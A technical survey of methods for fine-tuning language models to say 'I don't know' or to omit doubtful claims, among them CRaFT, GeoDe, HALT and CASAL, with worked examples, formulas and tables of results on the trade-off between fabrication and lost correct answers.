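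One is that similar questions get opposite labels, which they call static conflict. Suppose a model gives the right birthplace a probability of 52% for one minor composer and 48% for another, with a single wrong city taking the rest. Its internal states for the two questions may be almost identical, yet one training example tells it to answer and the other tells it to abstain. Zhu and colleagues looked for such pairs by comparing the internal state for each "I don't know" question with those for all the known questions. Many had a known neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same.)

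When a model can't tell two groups of examples apart, it minimizes its loss by giving each response a probability equal to its share of those examples. If 80% of them are labeled "I don't know", the model gives that response a probability of about 80%. If the most likely response is always picked, the model will then abstain on all of these questions, including the 20% it could answer.

The other explanation, dynamic conflict, is that the model's knowledge shifts during fine-tuning while the labels stay the same. To measure the shift, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. The probability of the right option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had started below 50%. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the figure was only 12%. Even the 69% overstates the conflict, because a rise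 from 20% to 21% counts as an improvement even though the model still doesn't know the answer.

Their method, CRaFT, uses this short training run to clean the data:

1. Measure how often the original model is right on each question and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers.
2. Train a copy briefly on questions the model already knows, then measure again.
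3. Discard questions the original model usually got wrong but the copy handles better.
4. Keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest, and give the unknown ones the answer "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the original model on what remains.

If the correct answer is Graz but the model answers Vienna in nine of ten samples and Graz in the other, it is usually wrong but quite certain, so CRaFT will probably leave the question out of the training data. This reduces contradictory labels, but it also removes examples of confident errors, the errors users are least likely to catch.

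The table gives percentages of all questions for Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained separate models for MMLU and TriviaQA, and tested the TriviaQA model on Natural Questions as well.

| Method | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | Natural Questions right | Natural Questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
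| Training with labels from correctness | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 27.5 |

For a method meant to cure over-abstention, CRaFT gives surprisingly few right answers. It gave fewer than the plain method in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four tests. It wins on the researchers' own summary measure, which simplifies to

score = right − wrong × (original model's right answers / original model's wrong answers)

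This is the penalty for wrong answers at which the original model scores zero. It is about 2 on MMLU and TriviaQA but only 0.7 on Natural Questions, where the original model makes more errors. With a penalty of 1 on TriviaQA, all four rows of the table have scores between 32 and 34 points per hundred questions, so training doesn't help. With a penalty of 3, the original model loses 33 points, the plain method earns 6 and CRaFT earns 11. CRaFT is therefore worth using where errors are heavily penalized, although the cleaner labels did not make the model more willing to answer.

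### Removing ambiguous examples with GeoDe

CRaFT judges certainty from the model's outputs. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's internal state instead. Their method, GeoDe, begins with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the internal state whether the model will answer a question correctly. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probe's decision boundary is a flat surface that separates "will be right" from "will be wrong", and the distance of a question from this surface is

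distance = (w · x + b) / length of w

where x is the internal state at the last layer, and w and b are the numbers the probe has learned. A positive distance means the probe expects a right answer. In an invented example with two-entry states, let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and b = −5:

| Question | x | Distance | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | (3, 4) | (9 + 16 − 5) / 5 = +4.0 | Paris |
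| Birthplace of a minor composer | (1, 0.6) | (3 + 2.4 − 5) / 5 = +0.08 | Discarded |
| Winner of the 2050 World Cup | (−1, −1) | (−3 − 4 − 5) / 5 = −2.4 | I don't know |

An and colleagues computed this distance for the other 77,622 TriviaQA training questions and kept the quarter farthest from the surface, about 19,400. Among the 10% of questions nearest the surface, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so labels there are not much better than chance.

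They trained only on TriviaQA, so the other three test sets are unfamiliar. To score highly below, a model has to do well both at answering questions the original model got right and at abstaining on those it got wrong.

| Test set | Llama-3-8B, R-Tuning | Llama-3-8B, GeoDe | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
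| SciQ, science exams | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA, very hard facts | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe improved every score, by about five points for Llama on unfamiliar questions and by one to three for Qwen. Plain R-Tuning generalized poorly to Natural Questions, where a prompt that allowed "I don't know" scored 58.7 for Llama and 59.8 for Qwen without any training.

Labeling with the probe and discarding ambiguous questions both contribute to the improvement. With the probe's labels but no filter, Llama scored 75.7 on TriviaQA and 62.5 on Natural Questions, so filtering adds about 1.5 points on each. Qwen scored 77.6 on TriviaQA when trained on the farthest quarter of the questions, 74.6 on a middle quarter and 73.2 on the nearest. Keeping only the farthest 6% cut the score to 68.1, probably because too few examples remained.

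A simpler filter does almost as well as GeoDe. It samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions on which all ten are right or all ten are wrong. Qwen scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions with this filter. An and colleagues also tested a version of GeoDe that reads the model's internal state after the answer instead of before it, which did no better, scoring 75.6 and 60.0. GeoDe's main advantage over the simple filter is that it needs less computation, since its probe can judge a question before the model starts answering.

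The combined score can hide a loss of right answers. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the original model got 71.2% of questions right and 28.8% wrong. R-Tuning brought this to 61.0% right and 11.8% wrong, and the after-answer version of GeoDe to 55.8% and 9.2%. Per hundred questions, GeoDe gave 5.2 fewer right answers than R-Tuning and 2.6 fewer wrong ones. When the researchers added a distracting passage, GeoDe did better on both counts, with 53.4% right and 13.0% wrong, compared with 50.4% and 15.3% for R-Tuning.

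### Replacing correctness labels with token probabilities

All these methods need reference answers at some stage. Zhang and colleagues had already tried sorting the questions without them. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers varied most. This scored higher than labelling by correctness in eight of twelve comparisons, though the training examples still contained the reference answers.

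Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, removed the reference answers altogether. The model answers each training question once, and its confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer:

confidence = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ) / m

Confidence in an answer is measured by the average natural log of its token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores (−0.11 − 0.22 − 1.20) / 3 = −0.51, while one with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 scores −0.09. The model is trained to answer "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest scores and to repeat its own answer to the rest, even if that answer is wrong.

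The researchers tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 700 questions for development and 700 for testing, drawn from PopQA and TriviaQA, with no person, place or other entity in both sets. Another model, Gemma 2 27B, judged whether the answers were right. Besides the untrained model, there were four conditions:

- ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers, without abstention
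- abstention wherever the model's answer was wrong, as in R-Tuning
- abstention wherever the model's confidence was low
- no abstention, but extra training weight on low-confidence questions

Ordinary fine-tuning had little effect. Giving the hard questions extra weight didn't reduce fabrication either, so practice on those questions can't explain the gains from abstention, although the researchers tested this condition on only 250 questions. The two abstention methods performed similarly. The table shows the share of answered questions that each model got wrong. The label-free method was set to answer roughly as many questions as the method with labels.

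| Model | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Coverage without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The two methods' confidence intervals overlap for every model. This doesn't prove the methods are equally good, and Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gaps in coverage slightly favour the label-free method. But the result is encouraging for anyone who lacks reference answers.

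It is less clear how many useful answers are lost. The paper reports about seven useful corrections for each correct answer lost, without giving the coverage. At the coverage in the table, the ratio is much lower. If the untrained Llama 8B answers everything, it gets 55.5% right and 44.5% wrong. After training it gets 31.8% right and 6.2% wrong, so it avoids 38 errors per hundred questions and loses 24 right answers, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The other five models range from about 2 to 1 for Qwen 8B to 4 to 1 for Qwen 1.7B.

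Even 4 to 1 is a modest gain for Qwen 1.7B, which gets 76% of the questions wrong, because abstaining at random would avoid about three errors for every right answer lost. For Llama 8B, random abstention would avoid only 0.8 errors per right answer lost, half of what the method achieves. The ratio of seven probably comes from a setting with much higher coverage, because the paper also mentions a case in which the model still answers 39% of all questions wrongly.

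The model was confident in most of those remaining errors (36% of all questions). Low token probability can't flag them, so training uses the wrong answers as targets. Labels would have turned the same examples into admissions of ignorance, so the near-tie is a little surprising. Perhaps models learn little from such labels because nothing in their internal state distinguishes these questions from ones they can answer.

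The study also leaves out the alternative that takes the least effort, withholding the untrained model's low-confidence answers. Asaria and colleagues mention this option but prefer a model that abstains without outside help. In a related comparison in *R-Tuning*, training on the variation among sampled answers gave higher average precision in all twelve cases than ordinary fine-tuning followed by sampling ten answers to every test question. Training also avoids the repeated sampling at test time.

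### Tracing abstention to single examples

A typical fine-tuning set contains tens of thousands of examples about everything from poetry to programming, and some of them affect abstention without anyone intending it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, searched for these examples in 64,000 items from Tülu 3, an openly available training collection. They wrote short abstentions for 300 questions that nobody can answer or that assume something false. Then they estimated how each training example affected the probability of those abstentions, using an influence function:

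influence = −g · H⁻¹ · h

g is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the probability of the abstentions fastest, and h is the direction that raises the example's own loss fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against h. H⁻¹ corrects for curvature, which is how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move in each direction. A positive result means that giving the example slightly more weight in training should make abstention more likely.

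In one helpful example, the request is for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply is that she is fictional. In a harmful one, the question is whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply compares them anyway.

The researchers took the 1,600 most helpful examples and the 1,600 most harmful, each 2.5% of the data, and changed one group at a time by deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting only the replies. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters afresh on each version of the data. They then compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

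Deleting and doubling examples had weak, inconsistent effects. Deleting harmful examples should increase abstention, but sometimes it had no effect or reduced abstention. Other weights did not help. Rewriting the replies as abstentions worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
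|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting replies to promise compliance instead made the models abstain less. The influence function estimates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, so it may poorly predict the effect of removing the example. Deletion also leaves thousands of similar examples in place, whereas rewriting trains the model on a new reply at a point where it is sensitive to the change.

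However, the rewritten data made the models more cautious but no more accurate in deciding when to abstain. With the harmful examples rewritten, OLMo2-7B correctly abstained on more questions, but the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%, and its accuracy in deciding when to abstain stayed at 70%. These figures imply that it abstained on roughly a quarter of the answerable questions, up from about a ninth. The effect resembles a constant bias toward abstention, though it was strongest on the two kinds of question the researchers had targeted.

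### How much data, and whose knowledge

The number of examples varies widely between the methods, and so does the share that admits ignorance.

| Method | Training examples | Share that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 5,575 on ParaRel, 2,448 on MMLU | The model's error rate, about 60% on ParaRel |
| CRaFT | 5,000 on MMLU, 10,000 on TriviaQA | 80% |
| GeoDe | About 19,400 | Set by the probe |
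| Label-free training | 700 | Adjustable |
| Rewriting by influence | 64,000 | 2.5% rewritten, plus any abstentions already in the data |

Seven hundred questions were enough to change a model's behaviour, so the mix of examples seems to matter more than their number. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 examples and raised the share with ordinary answers from 20% to 80%. Right answers and fabrications both rose, most steeply on the tests where the model knew the most. No mix eliminated both fabrication and over-abstention. CRaFT's 80% share of "I don't know" may therefore explain some of its lost answers, regardless of how good its labels are.

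The labels describe one model at one moment. On the 87,622 TriviaQA training questions, Llama-3-8B got 66.2% right and Qwen3-8B got 54.9%. Even if Llama knew everything Qwen knew, the two would need different labels on at least 11% of the questions, or about 9,800. The true number is probably larger, because each model will know some facts the other doesn't. Training Qwen on Llama's labels would encourage fabrication by teaching it to answer thousands of questions it would get wrong. The reverse would teach Llama to abstain on thousands it could answer. None of these studies tested this, so the size of the harm is unknown.

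Labels can also become outdated for the same model. Fine-tuning changes which questions it can answer, as CRaFT's short training runs show, and adding a search tool changes this much more. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore labels each question by whether the model can answer it with the retrieved documents in the prompt, and compares this approach with R-Tuning. Long answers need even finer labels, since a biography can be right except for one date. HALT therefore trains a model to leave out only the parts it can't get right.

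Training data about questions nobody can answer should be easier to share between models. Luo and colleagues found that OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B had 41.5% of their 1,600 most helpful examples in common and 49.5% of their most harmful ones. Using the smaller model's ranking to choose which replies to rewrite for the other three models generally still worked better than choosing at random. A developer could search for influential examples with a small model, but would still have to test the large one to learn which facts it knows, such as people's birthplaces.

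## HALT, which trains a model to leave out what it cannot get right

A long answer is often partly right, but methods that label whole questions, like R-Tuning, can teach a model only to answer in full or not at all. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar et al., 2025) instead trains a model to abstain partially, giving the parts it can get right and leaving out the rest.

### From a sampled answer to a training target

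HALT builds its training answers from the pretrained model's own attempts. It prompts the model with four example questions and answers, followed by a new question, and the model answers in the same style. A program splits this answer into pieces, and Llama3-405B, a much larger model, checks them against a reference, such as a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. HALT then fine-tunes the model on the pieces that pass.

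The table follows two answers through these stages. The mathematics problem comes from the paper, but the composer and the mistake in the solution are invented.

| Stage | Biography | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who was Anna Keller? | A triangle and a rectangle both have base 8 and height 5. What fraction of the rectangle's area is the triangle's? |
| Sampled answer | Anna Keller was an Austrian composer, born in Vienna in 1841, who wrote two operas. | Triangle: ½ × 8 × 5 = 20. Rectangle: 2 × (8 + 5) = 26. Fraction: 20/26 = 10/13. |
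| Pieces | (1) Austrian composer (2) born in Vienna (3) born in 1841 (4) wrote two operas | (1) triangle = 20 (2) rectangle = 26 (3) fraction = 10/13 |
| Check | 2 is wrong, since the reference has Graz. The others are right. | The first error is in 2, so 2 and 3 both count as wrong. |
| Training target | Anna Keller was an Austrian composer. She was born in 1841. She wrote two operas. | Triangle: ½ × 8 × 5 = 20. Unsure from here. |

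If every statement in a biography is wrong, the whole target becomes "Unsure from here". The fine-tuned model answers new questions without a reference or a checker, so it needs to have learned which of its statements are likely to be wrong.

Franzmeyer and colleagues score answers on two measures:

correctness = right pieces / pieces given

completeness = right pieces / pieces a full answer requires

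The combined score is F1, with correctness as precision and completeness as recall. If a full biography of Keller requires four facts, the sampled answer scores 75% on correctness, completeness and F1. The training target scores 100% on correctness, 75% on completeness and 86% on F1. Abstaining from the whole question would score zero on completeness.

### Steps that rest on earlier steps

Keller's birth year is right or wrong regardless of her birthplace, so HALT can delete one and keep the other. In the mathematics solution, later steps depend on earlier ones. The last step divides correctly but uses a wrong area, and deleting only the second step would leave 10/13 with no visible source. Removing one faulty line of code can also break every line after it. For mathematics and code, the checker therefore looks for the first error, and HALT cuts everything from there on.

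HALT can cut too much. If the model had got the triangle's area wrong and the rectangle's right, HALT would discard both, although neither depends on the other. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on. In the proof that √2 is irrational, for example, "p² is even" is valid only if the answer keeps "p² = 2q²" (*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, 2026). This approach would keep the rectangle's area. But it filters finished answers instead of training the model, and GPT-4o generates the graphs, so they may contain mistakes.

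HALT chooses between the two treatments by subject. It treats biographies as independent facts, and mathematics, code and medical explanations as chains.

### Setting the balance

To make a model more or less cautious, HALT samples five answers to each training question and ranks them by correctness. A setting called α determines which one becomes the basis of the target. A low α picks a poorer attempt, so less survives the check and the model learns to attempt less. These are the paper's own examples:

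| α | What the target says about Saint Daniel the Stylite | Where the triangle solution stops |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Date of death | After the triangle's area |
| 60% | Dates of birth and death, Christian saint | After the rectangle's area |
| 80% | The same, plus his feast day | At the answer, ½ |

All the targets are true, so they differ only in completeness. If the four facts about Daniel make a full answer, the three targets have combined scores of 40%, 86% and 100%. In the trained models, changing α moved correctness by about 17 points in either direction for Llama3-70B and 12 for Llama3-8B. Training on the worst attempts, however, could push both completeness and correctness close to zero.

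(The paper's formula selects the second, third or fourth answer from the bottom, while its text describes the third, fourth or fifth.)

Each value of α needs its own fine-tuned model. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes this as a general limit of abstention training, which ties each model to one answer rate.

The balance can also be set by scoring each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a training reward of 1 − ε for each right claim and −ε for each wrong one. As with the penalty rule for short answers, stating a claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being right exceeds ε.

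### What the models kept and lost

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B on Wikipedia biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and programming tasks. Their most cautious model was a Llama3-70B trained on all four subjects with α at 40%. On average, 87% of what it stated was correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. It supplied 25% of what full answers required, which Franzmeyer and colleagues report as 53% of the standard model's completeness.

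If these averages came from a single test, the standard model would give about 47 right and 45 wrong pieces for every hundred required, and HALT would give 25 right and 4 wrong. HALT therefore avoids nearly two errors for each right piece it loses, while cutting pieces at random would avoid about one. The combined score still falls from roughly 49% to 39% because it weighs completeness as heavily as correctness. Someone who minds a false statement as much as a missing true one should still prefer HALT.

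The next table gives combined scores averaged over the four models. "Random trimming" shortens the reference answers to HALT's length, and "all or nothing" trains the model to answer a question fully or decline it. In the last two columns, a full answer instead means what the pretrained model got right in its own attempt.

| Subject | Standard fine-tuning | Random trimming | All or nothing | HALT | Standard, known material | HALT, known material |
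|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 19.5 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 64.0 |
| Mathematics | 42.8 | 28.0 | 21.8 | 43.0 | 59.5 | 75.3 |
| Medicine | 72.5 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 72.3 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Programming | 36.0 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 81.8 |

HALT beat all-or-nothing abstention in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, which is good evidence for partial abstention. Its advantage over standard fine-tuning is much smaller. It won eight comparisons, lost seven and tied one, with an average lead of about one point. The paper's headline gain of 4% is an average over several baselines. HALT leads clearly in the last two columns, but those columns use its own training target as the ideal answer.

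The comparison with FactTune, which trains a model to prefer its more factual answers, covered only biographies. FactTune scored below HALT with Llama3-8B (24% versus 28%) but above it with Mistral-7B (20% versus 13%).

Franzmeyer and colleagues also used a language model to compare answers from HALT (with α at 60%) and the base Llama3-70B. Excluding ties, HALT won 50.8% of the comparisons overall, with 66% on biographies but 42 to 45% on the other subjects. They take this as a sign that HALT preserves the model's general ability. But the questions came from the same four subjects, so the test can't show whether HALT makes a model worse at other tasks, such as writing letters.

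### Errors in splitting and checking

On 300 hand-labelled Llama3-70B answers per subject, the checker misjudged on average 0.27 of 9.6 statements per biography and 1.14 of 7.9 lines per program. In mathematics, it misplaced the first error by about 0.6 steps.

The checker's 3% error rate in biographies could make a large share of the training set false, because the set keeps only the statements marked as right. Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B got about 6% of their biographical statements right, or 0.6 per biography. If the checker does as well on these models and all its mistakes are false statements marked as true, almost a third of what HALT keeps would be false. This may help explain why HALT did worse than standard fine-tuning on biographies with both models.

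Preparing to train with HALT also takes a lot of compute, because every new model has to answer each training question five times and a 405-billion-parameter model has to check the answers. The method can't use questions that lack a reference answer.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the check against outside evidence. Its method, Recall Rewrite, splits the existing training answers into claims and tests whether the model can recall each one. GPT-5-mini writes five questions about each claim, and the model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims. Becker and colleagues applied this method to 3,468 crowd-sourced conversations.

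The table compares three versions of Qwen 3 4B on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 varied subjects. UNIT-cut, an older method that needs fewer resources, removes training claims that the model assigns a low probability. The unsupported counts were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Training answers | Biographies: supported claims | Unsupported | Declined | WildHalu: supported claims | Unsupported | Declined |
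|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 | 2,460 | 2 |
| UNIT-cut | 5,043 | 6,140 | 3 | 8,111 | 1,880 | 0 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 | 1,160 | 55 |

Becker and colleagues emphasize Recall Rewrite, which has the highest share of supported claims. But UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims in biographies while losing almost no supported ones. Switching from UNIT-cut to Recall Rewrite removes another 1.7 unsupported claims for each supported claim lost on biographies, but only 0.4 on WildHalu. Recall Rewrite also declined 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of those 30 asked for creative writing, where there was little to get wrong.

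In another experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. On biographies, 39.1% of claims were supported when none of the factual claims in training were known. This rose only to 39.5% when half were known, but to 51.8% when all were. They didn't test shares between 50% and 100%, so it isn't clear how many checking errors a method like HALT can tolerate.

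### Letting the user choose

A single model that follows a requested level of accuracy would be more convenient than a separate model for each α. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to train one. Mistral-7B wrote biographies of 450 people and rated its confidence in every fact. For each biography, a program removed the facts with the lowest ratings until Wikipedia supported a target share of those left, and repeated this for targets from 10% to 100%. The fine-tuning prompt stated the target.

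This table shows how often biographies of 183 other people reached the requested level:

| Requested share of correct facts | No request in the prompt | Request, no training | Request and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but even the trained model missed the target more than three-quarters of the time. Oddly, the last column also shows that a user who wants 90% would do better to ask for 100%, since a fully correct biography meets the 90% target too. HALT's averages aren't directly comparable, because a model can have high average correctness and still produce many answers below a given level.

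*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) comes closer to a working, adjustable confidence threshold by making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. It then writes increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim, and the program picks the most specific version above the threshold. "Born in Vienna" might become "born in Austria", which is true of Keller.

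To measure what remains, Goren and colleagues count how many entities in a public database fit a claim:

information = 1 − ln(entities that fit the claim) / ln(all entities of that type)

"Born in London" fits 20,313 of about 12.4 million people and gets an information score of 0.39, while "born in England" gets 0.28. Replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none. Across five models, making claims less specific instead of deleting them reduced the area under the curve of error rate against information kept by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on other long answers.

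A user can set a target error rate, and the program finds the threshold by fact-checking answers to a sample of questions. Error rates on the remaining questions, averaged over repeated trials, came close to the target. Unlike HALT, the method needs several extra rounds of generation for every answer. It still fails when the model is confident and wrong.

### Silent gaps and named gaps

In mathematics, a model trained with HALT marks the point where its answer becomes uncertain, but in biographies it usually omits facts without marking the gap. A reader of the shortened text on Keller can't tell whether the birthplace is missing because the model couldn't give it reliably or because it seemed unimportant.

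Experts can notice such gaps. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists judged AI answers about research papers, and all ten raised some form of incompleteness without prompting. According to the study, subtle omissions can still do as much harm as large ones, because the answer looks sufficient. Automated reviewers are bad at noticing omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a model beat chance by 28 points at spotting wrong items added to a list, but by only 4 at finding items removed from it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) likewise found that models were poor at detecting deleted text, but much better when a placeholder marked the gap.

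Leaving out a fact can mislead readers, depending on the question. Readers don't expect a short biography to contain everything, and noting every unknown fact would be impractical. But if a user asks which operas Keller wrote and the model names only one of the two, the answer is true but misleading, because it implies that there was only one. The model can avoid this by adding a few words to say that something is missing.

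Franzmeyer and colleagues tried a version of HALT that keeps doubtful steps and labels them "Unsure". For Llama3-70B, the unlabelled steps were about as reliable as the output of ordinary HALT. When the labels were ignored, the answers were about as complete as those after standard fine-tuning. They did not try this version on biographies, where a model could keep listing doubtful facts indefinitely.

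Getting a model to indicate what it has left out may not require training. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models that left out important information because the user had a stored preference for short answers. A one-line instruction reduced the missing information only from 40% to 31% on average, but cut unannounced omissions from 30% to 5%.

Instructions to abstain also work well when a supplied text lacks the answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to use only the material and to say when it didn't cover something reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold 7% of the parts it could have answered. In contrast, Gong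 and colleagues' prompt alone achieved nothing. The difference makes sense because a model can check whether a document contains a fact, but it has no list of what it remembers to check.

Mohammadi's scoring treats silence and "I don't know" as equally acceptable, so the pilot doesn't show which of the two the models chose. In the parts they answered, the models sometimes made the subtler error of overstating the material. One model, asked whether bots were allowed, answered "No", although the material said only that many job sites prohibit them. A stricter judge found such overstatements or other unsupported additions in 17% of Claude's covered parts and 19% of Llama's, even with the added instruction.

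## CASAL, which writes a shift toward abstention into the weights

R-Tuning and HALT train a model on the words it should write. CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), a method from Meta, instead trains part of one layer to produce a different internal state, which the rest of the model turns into words. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) started with activation steering, which must be applied every time the model answers, and trained its effect into the weights.

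### Making a steering vector

To steer a model toward abstention, a researcher subtracts one average internal state from another, here with each state recorded as the model finishes reading a question:

v = average state for unknown questions − average state for known questions

Steering changes each state a to a + α × v, where α sets the strength. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition as the representative methods. Both use differences of this kind.

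In this invented example, the state has two entries, and the later layers make the model abstain whenever the second entry is larger than the first.

| Question | Original state | After adding v to every state | CASAL's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France (known) | (6, 1), answers | (4, 2), answers | (8, 0), answers |
| Capital of Burkina Faso (known) | (4, 3), answers | (2, 4), abstains | (6, 2), answers |
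| Birthplace of a minor composer (unknown) | (4, 2), answers | (2, 3), abstains | (2, 3), abstains |
| Mother of a minor duke (unknown) | (2, 4), abstains | (0, 5), abstains | (0, 5), abstains |

The averages are (5, 2) for the known questions and (3, 3) for the unknown ones, so v = (−2, 1). The original model invents a birthplace for the composer. Adding v prevents that but also suppresses the right answer about Burkina Faso. Scaling v by a smaller α doesn't help, because the first entry exceeds the second by 2 for the composer and by only 1 for Burkina Faso, so any α large enough to stop the fabrication also suppresses the right answer.

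CASAL avoids this by moving the states for known questions in the opposite direction. During training, the program uses labels to decide which way to move each state. There are no labels once the model is in use, so the layer must have learned to distinguish known questions from unknown ones.

### Training one layer to reproduce the shift

Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. A question counted as known if at least seven were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong. They dropped the rest, which for their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, came to about 5% of PopQA and 7% of TriviaQA. The targets are

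target for an unknown question = a + α × v

target for a known question = a − α × v

They chose the layer by testing ordinary steering at different depths and finding where it best reduced fabrication on unknown questions without suppressing correct answers to known ones. For Llama, they chose layer 16 of 32, with α = 4. At that strength, the average targets for the two groups are nine times as far apart as the original averages, because each group moves four times the length of v away from the other.

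The training itself involves only a copy of part of layer 16. The copy receives the recorded states from layer 15 and produces a new state â, and training reduces the squared distance to the target:

loss = average of |target − â|² over unknown questions + average of |target − â|² over known questions

In the example, α is 1, so every state starts one length of v from its target. The squared length of v is 4 + 1 = 5, so the loss starts at 5 + 5 = 10. If training moves the composer's state halfway to its target, from (4, 2) to (3, 2.5), its squared distance from the target falls from 5 to 1.25.

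After three passes through the data, the researchers put the trained weights back into the model. Training either of two matrices in the layer's MLP sublayer, or both, gave similar results. The loss contains no written replies, so the model isn't trained to produce the phrase "I don't know" and abstains using wording it had already learned.

### Fabrications avoided and answers lost

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with ordinary fine-tuning on written replies, DPO (which trains on pairs of better and worse replies), and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). In the next table, the TriviaQA models were trained on questions with Wikipedia sources and tested on questions with web sources. The PopQA models were trained on one group of questions and tested on another. The fabrication rate is the share of unknown questions the model tried to answer.

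| Method | TriviaQA: fabrication rate | TriviaQA: known questions right | PopQA: fabrication rate | PopQA: known questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.7% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.4% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 88.1% | 24.9% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 87.3% | 24.2% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 90.1% | 23.4% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline 30 to 40% reduction in fabrication seems to be in percentage points. The drop here is 18 points on TriviaQA and 51 on PopQA. CASAL has the lowest fabrication rate on both tests, but by less than a point, and ordinary fine-tuning keeps slightly more correct answers.

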